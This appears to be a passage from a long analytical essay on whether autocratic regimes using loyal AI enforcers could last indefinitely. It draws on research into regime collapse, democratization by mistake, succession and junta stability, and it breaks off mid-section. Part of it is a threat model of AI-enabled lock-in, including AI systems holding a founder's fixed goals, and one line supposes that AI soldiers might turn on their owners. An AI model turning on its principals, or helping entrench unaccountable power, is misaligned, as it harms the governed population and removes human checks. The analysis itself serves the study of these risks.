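Suppose AI removes some causes of collapse and leaves others in place. Statisticians call causes that can each end the same thing competing risks. When the yearly risk from each cause is small, the total yearly risk is close to the sum of the individual risks.

If five equally dangerous causes made up Ciliberti's historical rate of 1 in 298 a year, and AI eliminated four of them, the remaining cause would still end the regime after 1,490 years on average. The regime's chance of lasting a millennium would rise from 3.5% to 51%, but its chance of lasting a million years would still be below 1 in 10^290.

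If the regime instead cut the danger from each of the five causes a thousandfold, it would have only a 3.5% chance of lasting a million years. Removing most of the danger therefore helps very little on this timescale, and neglecting a single cause is enough to keep the regime from lasting that long.

The five equal causes are only an illustration, since no one has measured how the historical risk divides among them. Removing one cause can also create others. Replacing soldiers with AI systems would prevent military coups but add the risk that the AI systems fail or turn on their owners. Other changes could help the regime. A world government would remove both foreign armies and the unsettling example of happier neighbours.

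These connections affect the chance of eliminating every cause. If a regime had an independent 50% chance of eliminating each of five causes, it would eliminate all five only 3% of the time. At 90% each, it would do so 59% of the time. But Finnveden and colleagues rely on one remedy, loyal AI controlled by a dominant power, for most of the causes at once. Successes and failures would then each tend to occur together, making it more probable that the regime eliminates all the causes than independent odds suggest.

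### What ending ageing would do

Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, estimated the effect of one of the causes, the ageing of leaders. He described the work in an interview published as *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). He used data on political leaders to fit a Cox proportional hazards model, a standard way to estimate how much a factor such as age multiplies the chance of an event. He then modelled a world in which authoritarian leaders did not age. On average they stayed in power four years longer, on top of a typical tenure of about twelve.

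Treated as constant rates, those figures mean that the yearly risk of losing power falls from about 8.3% to 6.25%, so ageing accounts for only a quarter of the risk. Sandberg found that the risk actually starts high, drops as a ruler gets rid of competitors, and later climbs slowly, partly because of age. He said that few dictators die at home in bed and most fall to the powerful people around them.

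The estimate is informal, and Finnveden and colleagues, who cite it, still listed the published results as forthcoming in 2023. The starting figure also depends on which leaders a researcher counts. Geddes and colleagues give an average of about seven years before an autocratic leader loses office. The past may also understate the effect, because ageing matters more to older rulers and Nyrup reports in *The Case Against Eternal Life* that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950.

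The rulers who matter most for permanence may also face a much lower risk than the average. Caplan had told the same podcast that an ageless Stalin would have had an 80% chance of still ruling Russia, and Sandberg disagreed. Stalin died 65 years before the interview, in 1953, and at a constant risk of 6.25% a year the chance of holding on for that long is about 2%. Caplan's 80% implies a yearly risk of only about 1 in 290, nearly the same as that of an average empire in Ciliberti's data. In a reply to Howard (2024), in *Forever Leaders*, a reader makes the related point that dictators differ from democratic leaders more in how much their time in power varies than in its average length. Yet even at the risk Caplan's estimate implies, Stalin would have only about a 3% chance of ruling for a millennium.

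Ending ageing might benefit a regime more than it benefits its ruler, because it would remove handovers of power. At first sight, the evidence points the other way. According to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*, Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor examined all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still intact a year later in 87% of cases, against 43% after other kinds of exit. Kendall-Taylor's *When Dictators Die* concludes that death in office, unlike most leadership changes, rarely opens the way to a new regime.

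That comparison makes death in office look relatively harmless to regimes, because coups and civil wars are often attempts to bring down the regime itself. *Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken 2009) makes a cleaner comparison between successful and failed assassination attempts on world leaders, on the reasoning that luck largely decides the outcome. Successful assassinations of autocrats led, on average, to sustained moves toward democracy. The two findings are compatible if a sudden killing disrupts a regime more than a death its officials have had time to prepare for.

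Even the safer kind of ruler's death is too dangerous for a regime meant to be permanent. In the 79 cases, 13% of regimes fell within about a year of the death. The average autocratic regime in the data of Geddes and colleagues lasted roughly 14 years, so perhaps seven of those 13 percentage points represent regimes that would have fallen that year anyway. If a ruler died every twenty years, the other six points would add 0.3% a year to the risk of collapse, nearly as much as the whole historical rate for empires.

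### What a small chance of success is worth

The competing-risks calculation shows that partial success helps little, but it does not rule out complete success, and a small chance of complete success changes the forecast a great deal.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI cuts the annual hazard rate to 1 in 10 million, and that otherwise the old rate of 1 in 298 still applies. The regime then has about a 0.9% chance of lasting a million years. Its median lifespan is about 210 years, while its average lifespan is about 100,000. Such a regime will probably fall within a few centuries, but it also has a real chance of outlasting everything humans have built so far.

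| Chance that AI cuts the hazard rate to 1 in 10 million | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5% | effectively zero |
| 1% | 4.5% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 13% | 9% |
| 50% | 52% | 45% |

Finding another ten thousand collapsed kingdoms would leave the chance of lasting a million years near 0.9%. The fall of Rome or the Aztecs was equally probable whether or not AI can cut the rate of collapse for regimes that use it, so it cannot favor either hypothesis. Someone who starts by putting the chance at one in a billion will likewise end with an answer of about one in a billion.

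A skeptic can make better use of history by counting technologies of control instead of regimes, because this evidence bears on whether new tools change the rate at which regimes break down. Rulers have acquired writing, the telegraph, radio and computerized records, and none of these made a regime permanent. Djuve and colleagues found that the frequency of breakdowns since 1789 has risen and fallen in cycles with no steady trend, so two centuries of better tools did not bring a steady decline in risk.

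The record of past endings is not strong enough to settle the matter. By Laplace's rule, after *n* technologies of control have failed, the next has a 1 in *n* + 2 chance of succeeding, so the chance falls to 1% only after 98 failures. The rule favors new technologies because it starts by treating every rate of success as equally likely. But to justify a figure much lower than 1%, a skeptic needs a reason to think that AI in particular will fail, such as evidence that AI enforcers drift or that ruling groups split without help from soldiers.

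### What follows the fall of an autocracy

Even if the inductive argument succeeds, the end of a regime need not bring freedom. Geddes and colleagues recorded what followed each autocracy in their data. About 45% of leadership changes led to a change of regime, and more than half of the regimes that broke down gave way to another autocracy, so fewer than a quarter of leadership changes led to democracy.

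This happened in two different ways in Egypt and Iran. After Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak, another officer from Sadat's inner circle, replaced him and the regime carried on. In Iran, mass protests drove out the Shah in 1979, and Muslim clerics set up a new autocracy. Some endings even reduce freedom. Djuve and colleagues count smaller changes of rules as endings, so they divide the Shah's reign at the coup of 1953, which replaced a government under an elected prime minister with the Shah's personal rule.

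If half of all breakdowns lead to another autocracy, an unbroken run of autocracies contains two regimes on average. This fits Geddes and colleagues' finding that researchers who count only democratization as the end of an autocracy overestimate how long these regimes survive by about 100%. If nine in ten breakdowns led to another autocracy, the average run would contain ten regimes. If each regime lasted 1,490 years, autocracy would continue for about 15,000 years without any one regime coming close to permanence.

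Since the end of the Cold War, democracy has become more likely to follow the fall of a regime, but the odds depend on the kind of regime and how it falls. In *Portents of Pluralism*, Brownlee studied 158 regimes from 1975 to 2004. He found that regimes which allowed real electoral competition without being democratic were no more likely than others to lose power, but that electoral democracy was significantly more likely to follow them. Geddes and colleagues found preliminary evidence that democracy is less likely after violent or forced endings, and after dictatorships in which one person has wide personal control over policy.

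A regime that had replaced its officers and officials with AI enforcers would probably fall near the unfavorable end of that range. It would have held no contested elections, and very few people would hold power. Geddes and colleagues note that personal dictatorships tend to lack a professional army or a well-developed party that could survive the ruler and guarantee a negotiated exit. An automated regime might have neither, and if its enforcers obeyed whoever seized the controls, the next ruler would inherit a working apparatus of repression.

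## Rulers who change their minds or loosen their own grip

Alongside coups, the most common way for a regime to end is through changes that its own leaders guide. Skeptics of the permanence thesis can build an argument on this:

1. What rulers want changes over time, because a ruler changes or because a new one takes over.
2. Given enough time, someone who wants to loosen the regime's control will lead it.
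3. That person will be able to loosen it.
4. Once control has loosened, the regime will not get it back.

History has examples and counterexamples for every step. The argument succeeds only if all four hold for a regime run with AI.

### Four reasons for loosening control

Liberalization is a regime loosening its own grip, through anything from freer speech to contested elections. It can look like evidence of preference change, a shift over time in what human rulers want, even when a ruler who frees prisoners or calls an election wants exactly what he wanted ten years earlier. One way to tell the possible reasons apart is to ask whether he would have gone ahead if he had known that he would lose power as a result.

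| Reason for liberalizing | What the ruler wants | If he knew he would lose power |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere change of values | A freer country | He might well go ahead |
| Strategic concession from strength | To keep governing, by winning elections | He would refuse |
| Concession under threat | To avoid something worse, such as a revolution | He would go ahead if refusing looked worse |
| Miscalculation | To strengthen the regime | He would refuse |

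Only a sincere change of values is preference change. In the other cases, the ruler's aims stay the same while his situation or his beliefs about it change. The difference matters because AI could make a ruler safer and better informed without changing his values. The two are often hard to tell apart in practice, since motives are mixed and rulers' memoirs tend to be self-serving.

### How often democracy arrives by mistake

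*Democracy by mistake* (Treisman 2020) is the most thorough attempt to sort real cases. It covers democratizations between 1800 and 2015. Researchers disagree about what counts as a democratization, so Treisman used eight definitions, which together gave 316 episodes. He dropped 46 that matched no identifiable reform, leaving 270. Drawing on more than 2,000 histories, diaries, newspapers, diplomatic cables and other sources, he wrote a synopsis of each episode, then rated how well various explanations fitted on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes".

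Treisman calls a choice a mistake if another feasible course had a better expected payoff, judged by the real odds rather than the ruler's beliefs. A ruler who reasons perfectly from false information therefore makes a mistake. Losing a sensible gamble is not a mistake by this definition, nor is deliberately giving up power to avoid bloodshed.

Averaged over the eight definitions, at least one mistake by the incumbents probably or very probably contributed to 74% of democratizations, with a range of 67% to 85% depending on the definition. Another 23% were deliberate. In the remaining 3%, the ruler fell before any reform began and had made no clear error. In his Asterisk essay *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman gives the example of Juan de Dios Martínez Mera, a president of Ecuador whom strikes and protests forced out during the Great Depression. It is hard to think of anything that would have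 saved him.

Even the 23% overstates how often rulers changed their values. Treisman tested five theories of why rulers might choose democracy, none of which requires a change of values: to head off a revolution, to win new voters, to motivate citizens in wartime, to curb patronage or to settle a long deadlock. About a third of the deliberate cases fit one of these theories. In the rest, the leaders had other reasons, including foreign occupation and international pressure.

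These results help the skeptic less than they seem to, because AI could remove the conditions that made many of the mistakes fatal. Alienating the army or security services contributed to 26% of democratizations, mishandling elections to 22% and failures abroad to 17%. (The shares overlap, since half of the episodes involved two or more mistakes.) A dominant institution with loyal AI enforcers would have no officers to alienate, no need to hold elections and no foreign enemies. Violence that backfired contributed to 22%, but it brings down a regime only if angry crowds or appalled insiders have the power to overthrow it. Two kinds of mistake would still be dangerous. Concessions that got out of hand contributed to 10% of democratizations, and choosing a leader who turned out to be a reformer or a weak defender of the regime contributed to 8%.

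AI could also help rulers make fewer mistakes. Treisman points out that opinion polls mislead when people are afraid to answer honestly, and that apparently solid support can vanish within weeks. Mass surveillance would help with both problems. But some rulers have good information and ignore it. Adolphe Thiers begged King Louis-Philippe of France to give the vote to another 50,000 or 100,000 people. The king refused because he would lose his majority, and the revolution of 1848 overthrew him.

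There are two reasons for caution about the 74%. Treisman studied only cases in which democratization happened, so he cannot tell how often autocrats make the same mistakes and survive. An unlucky decision may also look like an error once the ruler has fallen. A research assistant recoded 14 random cases and, like Treisman, classified 12 of them as democratization by mistake. That shows that two people can apply the rules consistently, but the assistant used the same sources, written by people who knew the outcomes.

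### Ruling parties that expect to win

Some autocrats allow free elections because they expect to win them. The political scientists Slater and Wong (2012) distinguish a military government, which leaves office when it hands over to elected politicians, from a ruling party, which only agrees to compete when it holds free elections. In *The Strength to Concede* (2013), they write that such parties exist to keep ruling, and "not necessarily to remain authoritarian".

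Slater and Wong call the strategy "conceding-to-thrive" and think it needs three conditions. The party must be much stronger than its opponents, usually because it has long controlled a capable state that delivered growth. It must also have clear warning that its best days are over, such as a disappointing election, a financial crisis, protests that unite several classes or pressure from a foreign patron. Finally, its leader must judge that reform will preserve its power longer than repression would. A party at its peak sees no reason to take the risk, and a party close to collapse expects to lose. They call the period between these points the "bittersweet spot".

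*Democratization Through Strength* (Democracy Paradox, 2022) cites Michael Miller, who makes the related claim that democratization is most likely when it shifts power as little as possible. Leaders accept it when they are already weak under autocracy or expect to be strong under democracy.

An AI-run regime might never reach the bittersweet spot. The warnings that Slater and Wong describe matter to a party that needs votes, foreign support or at least public acquiescence. A dominant institution with loyal AI enforcers could lose all its popularity and stay in power. It would gain nothing from a contested election unless its rulers had come to value elections for their own sake.

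The two accounts also classify some of the same leaders differently. Slater and Wong count B. J. Habibie, who succeeded the dictator Suharto in Indonesia and allowed free elections in 1999, among the leaders who conceded strategically. Treisman lists him among the covert reformers whom a regime promoted by mistake. Slater and Wong point out that Golkar, the old ruling party, had joined every coalition government since those elections. Treisman stresses that Habibie's reforms undermined Golkar's bosses and the generals. Both points can be true, so the outcome is weak evidence of what a ruler intended.

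### Taiwan, South Korea and the Soviet Union

Chiang Ching-kuo inherited Taiwan's one-party state from his father, Chiang Kai-shek, along with martial law dating from 1949. In September 1986, dissidents founded the Democratic Progressive Party, although new parties were still illegal. Chiang let it compete in that December's elections and promised to legalize new parties. In July 1987 he ended martial law, though new security rules took its place.

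People at the time disagreed about Chiang's motives. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Reform in Taiwan*, the most common explanation was that he hoped to leave a favorable legacy, despite resistance from the top of his own party, the Kuomintang. Chiang said the party had to adapt to changing times, Taiwan Today reported. Many scholars instead credited pressure from dissidents, while other observers pointed to Taiwan's image in the United States, its main arms supplier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Martial Law in Taiwan to End Tonight*. The disagreement continued long after his death. In South China Morning Post's *People power — not politicians — put Taiwan on path to democracy*, a later president credits the public, while the Kuomintang credits Chiang.

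The evidence about what his party expected is better. Before the December 1986 election, officials predicted that the Kuomintang would win about 70% of the vote, according to Los Angeles Times' *New Party Polls Strong Support Against Ruling Kuomintang in Taiwan Elections*. The new party took about 23% and won 12 of the 73 legislative seats at stake, which left the Kuomintang's hold on power unshaken, according to Time's *Taiwan*. Chiang died in January 1988. His successor, Lee Teng-hui, carried the reforms much further and won Taiwan's first direct presidential election in 1996. The Kuomintang did not lose the presidency until 2000, and its angry veterans expelled Lee.

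Taiwan is the best example of conceding to thrive, because the ruling party stayed in office for more than a decade after the old rules ended. Chiang Ching-kuo was 77 and in poor health when he ended martial law, and if the common explanation is right, he also wanted to secure his legacy. A ruler who did not expect to die would lack that motive.

In South Korea, the ruling group was under more pressure. President Chun Doo-hwan, a general who had taken power after a coup, wanted an electoral college to install his ally Roh Tae-woo as the next president. In June 1987, huge crowds demanded a direct vote, and on 29 June Roh agreed to one. He wanted the presidency, but the evidence of how he expected the vote to go is indirect. He also promised to restore the political rights of Kim Dae-jung, one of two opposition leaders with a national following. Both opposition leaders ran that December and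 won about 55% of the vote between them, but Roh became president with about 37%.

Slater and Wong treat this as a confident concession. According to a review of their later book in Inside Story, they hold that rulers in developmental Asia did not think they faced a revolution or imminent collapse. Treisman, however, lists South Korea as a probable case of rulers extending political rights to head off a revolution. The size of the protests supports Treisman, as does Roh's 37% of the vote, far below the commanding majority that Slater and Wong say such parties expect. Still, Roh's side benefited from the decision, merging with part of the opposition in 1990 and holding the presidency until 1998. Denney (2013), in *The Strength to Concede in Developmental Asia*, argues that authoritarianism lingers over South Korean politics. Chun and Roh fared worse personally, since a court convicted both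 in 1996 for the coup and the killing of protesters.

In Treisman's reading of his memoirs, Mikhail Gorbachev wanted a humane socialism under a revived Communist Party, with the Soviet Union's borders unchanged. He expected his reforms to strengthen the system, but they set off conflicts he could not manage. Asked whether he was moving left or right, he admitted to "going around in circles". In August 1991, eight hardliners tried to seize power and failed. By the end of the year, the party had lost power and the Soviet Union no longer existed.

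Gorbachev's colleagues misjudged him, just as he misjudged what his reforms would do. Vitaly Vorotnikov, a fellow member of the party's ruling Politburo, wrote that they had believed in him for a very long time and understood what was happening "far too late". Gorbachev might have foreseen the effects of his reforms with better information about public opinion, but to avoid choosing him, the Politburo would have had to know in 1985 what he would and would not be willing to do five years later.

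### Where the old rulers kept or regained control

In 1989, two years before the Moscow coup, Deng Xiaoping faced a similar choice between reformers and hardliners. He had done more than anyone to open China's economy, but when protesters filled Tiananmen Square he sided with the hardliners. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books (1991), he had just enough authority to overcome divisions in the army and carry out the crackdown, and Soviet communism might conceivably have survived if Gorbachev had joined the plotters. Deng wanted growth under party rule, which continues today, and his choice suggests that he expected political concessions to end it.

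Deng's case weakens the second premise, because a leader can radically reform the economy and still defend the regime. It also shows that rulers do not reliably mellow with age. Deng was 84 when he ordered the crackdown, seven years older than Chiang was when he ended martial law. Slater and Wong would attribute the difference to the strength of the two parties. Their later book argues that China's leaders refused to concede in 1989 because the party was too weak. In 2012 they also doubted that the party would recognize its own bittersweet spot, because it holds no competitive elections that could warn it of decline.

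Myanmar is evidence against the fourth premise, that a regime which loosens control will not get it back. In 2010 its generals held the first elections since 1990, which the main opposition party, the National League for Democracy, boycotted. The party's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, entered parliament in 2012. Her party won the 2015 election by a landslide and in 2016 formed a government that shared power with the army, as The Asan Forum's *Myanmar’s Democratic Backsliding in the Struggle for National Identity and Independence* describes. The generals had kept control of the means of force, and their 2008 constitution gave the army a quarter of the seats in parliament and therefore a veto over constitutional change. They seized power again in 2021, and the Stimson Center's *Transforming Civil-Military Relations* describes that coup as the latest sign of a deeply unsettled relationship between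 soldiers and civilians.

The generals' motives are obscure, but the constitution suggests that they wanted elected politicians to govern within limits set by the army, and expected those limits to hold. In *Authoritarian resilience through top-down transformation*, Ruzza, Gabusi and Pellegrino classify the opening as a way for an authoritarian regime to survive, noting that the rulers started it and controlled its pace through repression and political engineering. Whoever commands the enforcers can reverse a liberalization, and a ruler with AI enforcers could do so without having to persuade any officers.

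### Succession and the outside world

Bryan Caplan (2010) attributes the Soviet collapse to a change of generation. Replying to a fellow economist who blamed corruption, he argued that Soviet rulers behaved worst in the 1930s, when the regime was most secure. He thinks it fell because half-hearted communists like Gorbachev took over and would not kill on the scale needed to keep power, whereas Stalin would have murdered a few million people and stayed.

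Readers raised two good objections in the comments. One pointed out that mass murder would not have made the Soviet economy more productive. Caplan's claim still holds if a regime can be both poor and secure, as North Korea's has been for decades. The other asked how a mild man could rise to the top of a system that is supposed to promote the ruthless.

In a 2005 post on Econlib, Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders hands power to believers. While freer countries exist, the regime also has to keep up with them, so its future leaders must study and visit them and deal with their people. What they see there demoralizes them, and they lose their faith in the regime. If the regime isolates them instead, it falls behind.

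Exposure to other societies does not always lead rulers to loosen their grip. Deng lived in France for about five years as a young man, and Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, but neither gave up one-party rule. A ruler may lose faith in the official ideology and still want to stay in power, or fear what would happen to him if he left. The dilemma is strongest for regimes whose leaders will kill for the system only if they believe in it.

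Some of Caplan's readers proposed a different explanation. One compared the Soviet leadership to a family business in which the founder builds the business, his son learns it from him, and the grandson grows up around it but cannot run it. If that is what happened, sealing the borders would not have helped. A world government would escape Caplan's dilemma, because it would have no richer neighbours to demoralize its heirs, but its third generation would still grow up in comfort and might be unable to govern.

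### Rulers who do not age

Caplan's argument depends on succession, which rulers have long tried to avoid by prolonging their lives. 80,000 Hours' *Stable totalitarianism* repeats some examples that MacAskill collected. Chinese emperors took elixirs that probably contained lead, and Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans. Nursultan Nazarbayev of Kazakhstan spent millions on research that reportedly produced a yogurt drink. A method that did stop a ruler from aging might close the main route by which regimes change their aims.

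Treisman's other research suggests that this route is important. In *Income, Democracy, and the Cunning of Reason*, Treisman (2012) found that rising national income makes governments more democratic, but only over 10 to 20 years. In the short run, growth helps the incumbent survive, and the democratic breakthrough usually comes only after the incumbent leaves office. Treisman first argued that rulers become more conservative the longer they serve. In a later journal version, he emphasized selection instead. Reformist autocrats soon either democratize or lose power, so few long-serving rulers are reformers.

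If tenure makes rulers conservative, a ruler who lived for centuries would become less likely to reform with every decade. If the pattern comes from selection, rulers who last forty years seldom wanted reform to begin with, and the pattern is no evidence of what they would want after four hundred.

Robin Hanson notes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that individual people change their values within a single lifetime. Nobody has observed a human mind for more than about 120 years, so there is no evidence on whether values settle permanently in old age or keep changing. Hanson also compares immortal AI systems with firms and nations, but these are a poor guide to an immortal ruler because they constantly replace their members and compete with rivals.

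Over a long enough period, even slow changes in a ruler's values would be enough to end his regime. If an ageless ruler had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of deciding to give up control, his regime would have a 90% chance of surviving that risk for a millennium and less than a 1 in 10^43 chance of surviving it for a million years. But values can change without moving toward freedom. A ruler might replace one cruel project with another, or lose interest in ideology but keep the police. His regime would then outlast his original goals, and only the version of the permanence thesis that concerns governing goals would be false.

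Agelessness would make a ruler less likely to be replaced, but obedient AI enforcers would also give him more freedom to act on a change of heart. Chiang had to overcome resistance in his own party, and hardliners tried to remove Gorbachev by force. If AI enforcers obeyed only the ruler, no colleague could block him.

### Screening successors and tying their hands

A regime that still has successions can try to choose safer people, but Franco's attempt failed. He packed Spain's institutions with hardliners and declared that everything was "tied up, and well tied". He also chose Prince Juan Carlos as his successor and let Adolfo Suárez rise through the system, although he had noted Suárez's "dangerous" ambition. After Franco's death, Juan Carlos became king, and Suárez, as his prime minister, dismantled the dictatorship.

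Treisman distinguishes leaders who were secret reformers all along from those who became reformers later and those who were just weak. Reliable lie detection, which 80,000 Hours lists among the technologies that might help a dictator, could expose the secret reformers. It could not expose a candidate who sincerely believes in the regime but will change his mind in fifteen years. To catch him, a group would have to keep testing the ruler after he took office and be able to remove him if he failed. That group would then hold the real power, and its members could change their minds or fall out with one another.

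Even excellent screening of successors leaves some risk. Suppose a regime changes leaders every 20 years and only one in 2,000 new leaders will dismantle it. The regime then has a 97.5% chance of avoiding such a leader for 1,000 years, but about a 1 in 70 billion chance of avoiding one for a million years.

The alternative is to make the successor's wishes irrelevant. Founders have tried to do this with constitutions, but people interpret and enforce constitutions, and a determined successor can replace those people. A stronger method, proposed by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, is to entrust the founder's stored goals to loyal AI systems. This is the best reply to the argument from preference change, because if it works, no human successor can end the regime by changing their mind. Whether the AI systems would keep to those goals as they learned is a separate problem.

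### Why a ruler would bind himself

To protect the regime against every change of mind, a ruler would have to protect it from himself as well as his heirs. He would have to build an army that would refuse his own orders if he later tried to change the regime.

Chile's constitution of 1980, written under Augusto Pinochet's rule, required a plebiscite on whether he should stay in power. He accepted this requirement because he was certain he would win. When he lost in 1988, he demanded a state of emergency, according to other members of the junta. They blamed him for the crisis and refused. The requirement constrained him only because people with power of their own were willing to hold him to it.

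A ruler might still have reasons to bind himself knowingly. He might fear dementia, blackmail, or the influence of a future favorite. Allies might support him only if he could prove he would never turn on them. A true believer might care more about the cause than about his own authority, and regard any future doubts as a kind of illness.

The reasons against an irrevocable arrangement are at least as strong. Many rulers value power itself, and the arrangement would take it away from them. A ruler who expects to learn more has reason to let his later self decide, since a person who changes his mind after reflection usually thinks the new view is better. He also knows that rulers blunder. In 2011, Gorbachev was asked whether he had made mistakes in office, and he named five. An error in the founding instructions of an irrevocable arrangement would be permanent, and the ruler would have to live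 under it.

A ruler could compromise by allowing a change to the regime's goals only if he consents to it twice, ten years apart. That would protect him against a whim or a kidnapper, but it would not stop him if he had slowly and sincerely changed his mind, so the regime could still change if his preferences did.

The skeptic cannot rely on this reluctance forever, though, because the argument from preference change assumes that, given enough time, almost any goal will appeal to some ruler. If some ruler will eventually want to free his subjects, some ruler may eventually want to bind all his successors, and the outcome depends on which happens first. Suppose, for illustration, that each year a regime had a 1 in 300 chance of ending through its ruler's own reforms and a 1 in 1,000 chance that its ruler would make its goals irrevocable. The second event would come first about 23% of the time.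 Reform can also be temporary, as it was in Myanmar, and each new autocracy would bring another chance of a ruler who wanted to make his goals irrevocable. The second rate cannot be estimated from history, since no ruler has yet had the means to do this.

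## Splits inside very small ruling groups

A regime can fall even when everyone at the top wants to keep it, because they may fight over who should run it. Skeptics argue that nobody rules alone, so there is always a group at the top. Its members can gain by pushing one another out, and no court or police force stands above them to prevent it. Given enough time, the skeptics conclude, one of these fights will destroy the regime.

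### Who removes autocrats

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. The count excludes leaders who died naturally or were replaced through an election, a vote of a ruling body or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of the 316 fell.

| How the leader fell | Leaders | Share |
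|---|---|---|
| Regime insiders removed him | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Resignation under public pressure to democratize | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Insiders are people from the leader's inner circle, the government, or the police and army. Svolik calls all 205 removals coups, although soldiers did not carry out every one. The term covers both Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 and the army officers' removal of Ghana's president, Kwame Nkrumah, in 1966. Coups are still the largest category even when leaders who lasted less than a year are excluded.

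Insiders also played a part in some popular uprisings. In December 1989 a crowd of roughly 100,000 in Bucharest turned on the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and protests spread across the country. He fell within three days, after the army refused to keep using force. If loyal machines had replaced the soldiers, the crowd might have lost.

Other datasets give different totals but show a similar pattern. The manuscript *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports that one widely used list records 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. Another records only about 145 irregular exits of any kind between 1945 and 2015, more than half of them by coup.

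All these figures count removals of leaders. After Khrushchev's fall the Communist Party governed for another 27 years, and fewer than half of the leadership changes that Geddes and colleagues recorded brought a change of regime. Svolik's count is therefore good evidence that ruling groups split, but much weaker evidence that splits destroy regimes.

Svolik traces the splits to two conditions that all dictatorships share. No independent authority can enforce an agreement between a dictator and his allies, and violence ultimately settles their disputes. The allies can deter the dictator from taking more than his agreed share only by threatening to overthrow him. AI enforcers would change both conditions, but whether they would make a ruling group more stable depends on who controls them.

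### Why supporters stay loyal

Insiders are dangerous to a ruler, yet most of them are loyal most of the time. Selectorate theory, which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith published with two colleagues in 2003, offers an explanation that starts from the sizes of two groups. The selectorate is the pool of people from whom a ruler could draw his supporters. The winning coalition, another name for the ruling coalition, is the part of that pool whose support he needs.

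Suppose a ruler needs 1,000 supporters from a pool of a million and pays each of them $100,000 a year. A rival can offer one of them money now to defect, but cannot credibly promise to keep him on, because once in power the rival can choose his own 1,000 from the same million. If the rival chose at random, the defector would have a 0.1% chance of a place, and his expected income would fall from $100,000 a year to $100. If the pool held only 2,000 people, his chance would be 50% and his expected income $50,000. The smaller the coalition is relative to the pool, the more a supporter has to lose by defecting and the less the ruler has to pay to keep him.

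Rulers can exploit this by keeping the coalition small and the pool of possible replacements large. A party with millions of members and a few hundred important posts does both, so every official knows that many others want his job.

AI could upset the arrangement by making the pool unnecessary. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) explores an unlikely but extreme outcome in which capable AI and humanoid robots end the mutual dependence between capital, skill and labor that has lasted throughout history. In this scenario, military power no longer depends on population size, and elites have a reason to undo twentieth-century reforms such as public education.

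Officials such as police chiefs lose their leverage when a ruler can replace them with software, but the people who control the software have leverage of their own. Suppose five people hold all the access to the systems that command the enforcers, and any three of them can run the regime. A member who deserts one faction for another has about a 60% chance of a place in the next ruling group if the rival chooses at random, and probably a better chance because the rival needs his access. The ruler cannot threaten to replace him with one of a million hopefuls unless the ruler can transfer his access to someone else. In a group this small, selectorate theory no longer gives a reason to expect loyalty.

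The theory also suggests that the group would keep getting smaller. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, argue that leaders liberalize when the public is the greater threat and narrow their institutions when elites are. To test this, they estimate the risks of revolution and coup from factors such as the leader's health. AI enforcers would remove most of the threat from the public, so a ruler would have reason to narrow his institutions and little reason to liberalize them.

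### When a small group is stable

The economist Gordon Tullock thought that members of a junta would plot against each other and the losers would drop out, a process that would "tend over time to lead the junta into becoming just one man". Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin quote this passage and point out that nobody had formally modeled the process until recently. Their own model, set out in *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006) and published in a journal in 2008, shows that the process can stop before only one man is left.

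Each member of the group has a fixed amount of power. Any subgroup with more than half of the total can expel everyone else, and expelled members cannot return. The remaining members share the spoils in proportion to their power, so each would like to belong to the weakest group that can win. But no one will join an expulsion if he would be expelled next. A group of one is always stable, and a larger group is stable if every subgroup strong enough to expel the others would itself be unstable.

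Suppose a ruling group has three members with power 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so no member has more than half, and two must act together to expel the third.

| Pair that could act | Its power against the third member's | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 7 against 5 | 4 expels 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 8 against 4 | 5 expels 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 9 against 3 | 5 expels 4 |

If two members of a three-person junta removed the third, the weaker of the two would be the next victim, so he refuses to take part. All three stay, although none trusts the others. Two-person juntas almost never last, because one partner is nearly always stronger, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that three-person juntas should be more common.

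If a fourth member with power 10 joins, the total rises to 22, and the original three hold 12 of it, just over half. They can expel the newcomer, and they know they will be safe from each other afterwards. Even if he allied with the two strongest, he would hold 10 of the alliance's 19 and could then expel both. None of the three will therefore join him, and they expel him even though he is the strongest of the four.

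A weak newcomer can be just as disruptive. If the fourth member has power 2 instead of 10, the stable winning coalition with the least total power is made up of the members with 2, 3 and 4. Together they hold 9 of the 14 units of power and can expel the member with 5, so a leader who brings in a weak junior colleague may create the majority that removes him.

Tiny groups can be stable, and adding members does not always help. If all the members had nearly equal power, the stable sizes would be one, three, seven and fifteen. A group of four would shrink to three, because any three members could expel the fourth and then be safe.

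Stability depends on how power is distributed, so a group that is stable now may not stay stable for a million years. The group whose members have power 3, 4 and 5 survives only while those numbers stay in a certain range. If the strongest member's power grows from 5 to more than 7, he can expel the other two. If any member dies, the remaining pair is unstable. Even if such a shift happened only once in 50,000 years on average, the group would have a 98% chance of lasting a millennium but only about a 1 in 500 million chance of lasting a million years.

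The model also assumes that everyone knows how strong everyone else is and that the stronger side always wins, but real plotters can't be sure of either. Svolik argues that even a little uncertainty about whether a rebellion would succeed makes allies hesitate, which lets a dictator gradually take power until they can no longer stop him.

### What power consists of when AI does the enforcing

The numbers in the model stand for things such as loyal regiments, money and followers. If AI systems did the policing and soldiering, a member's power would come mainly from three sources.

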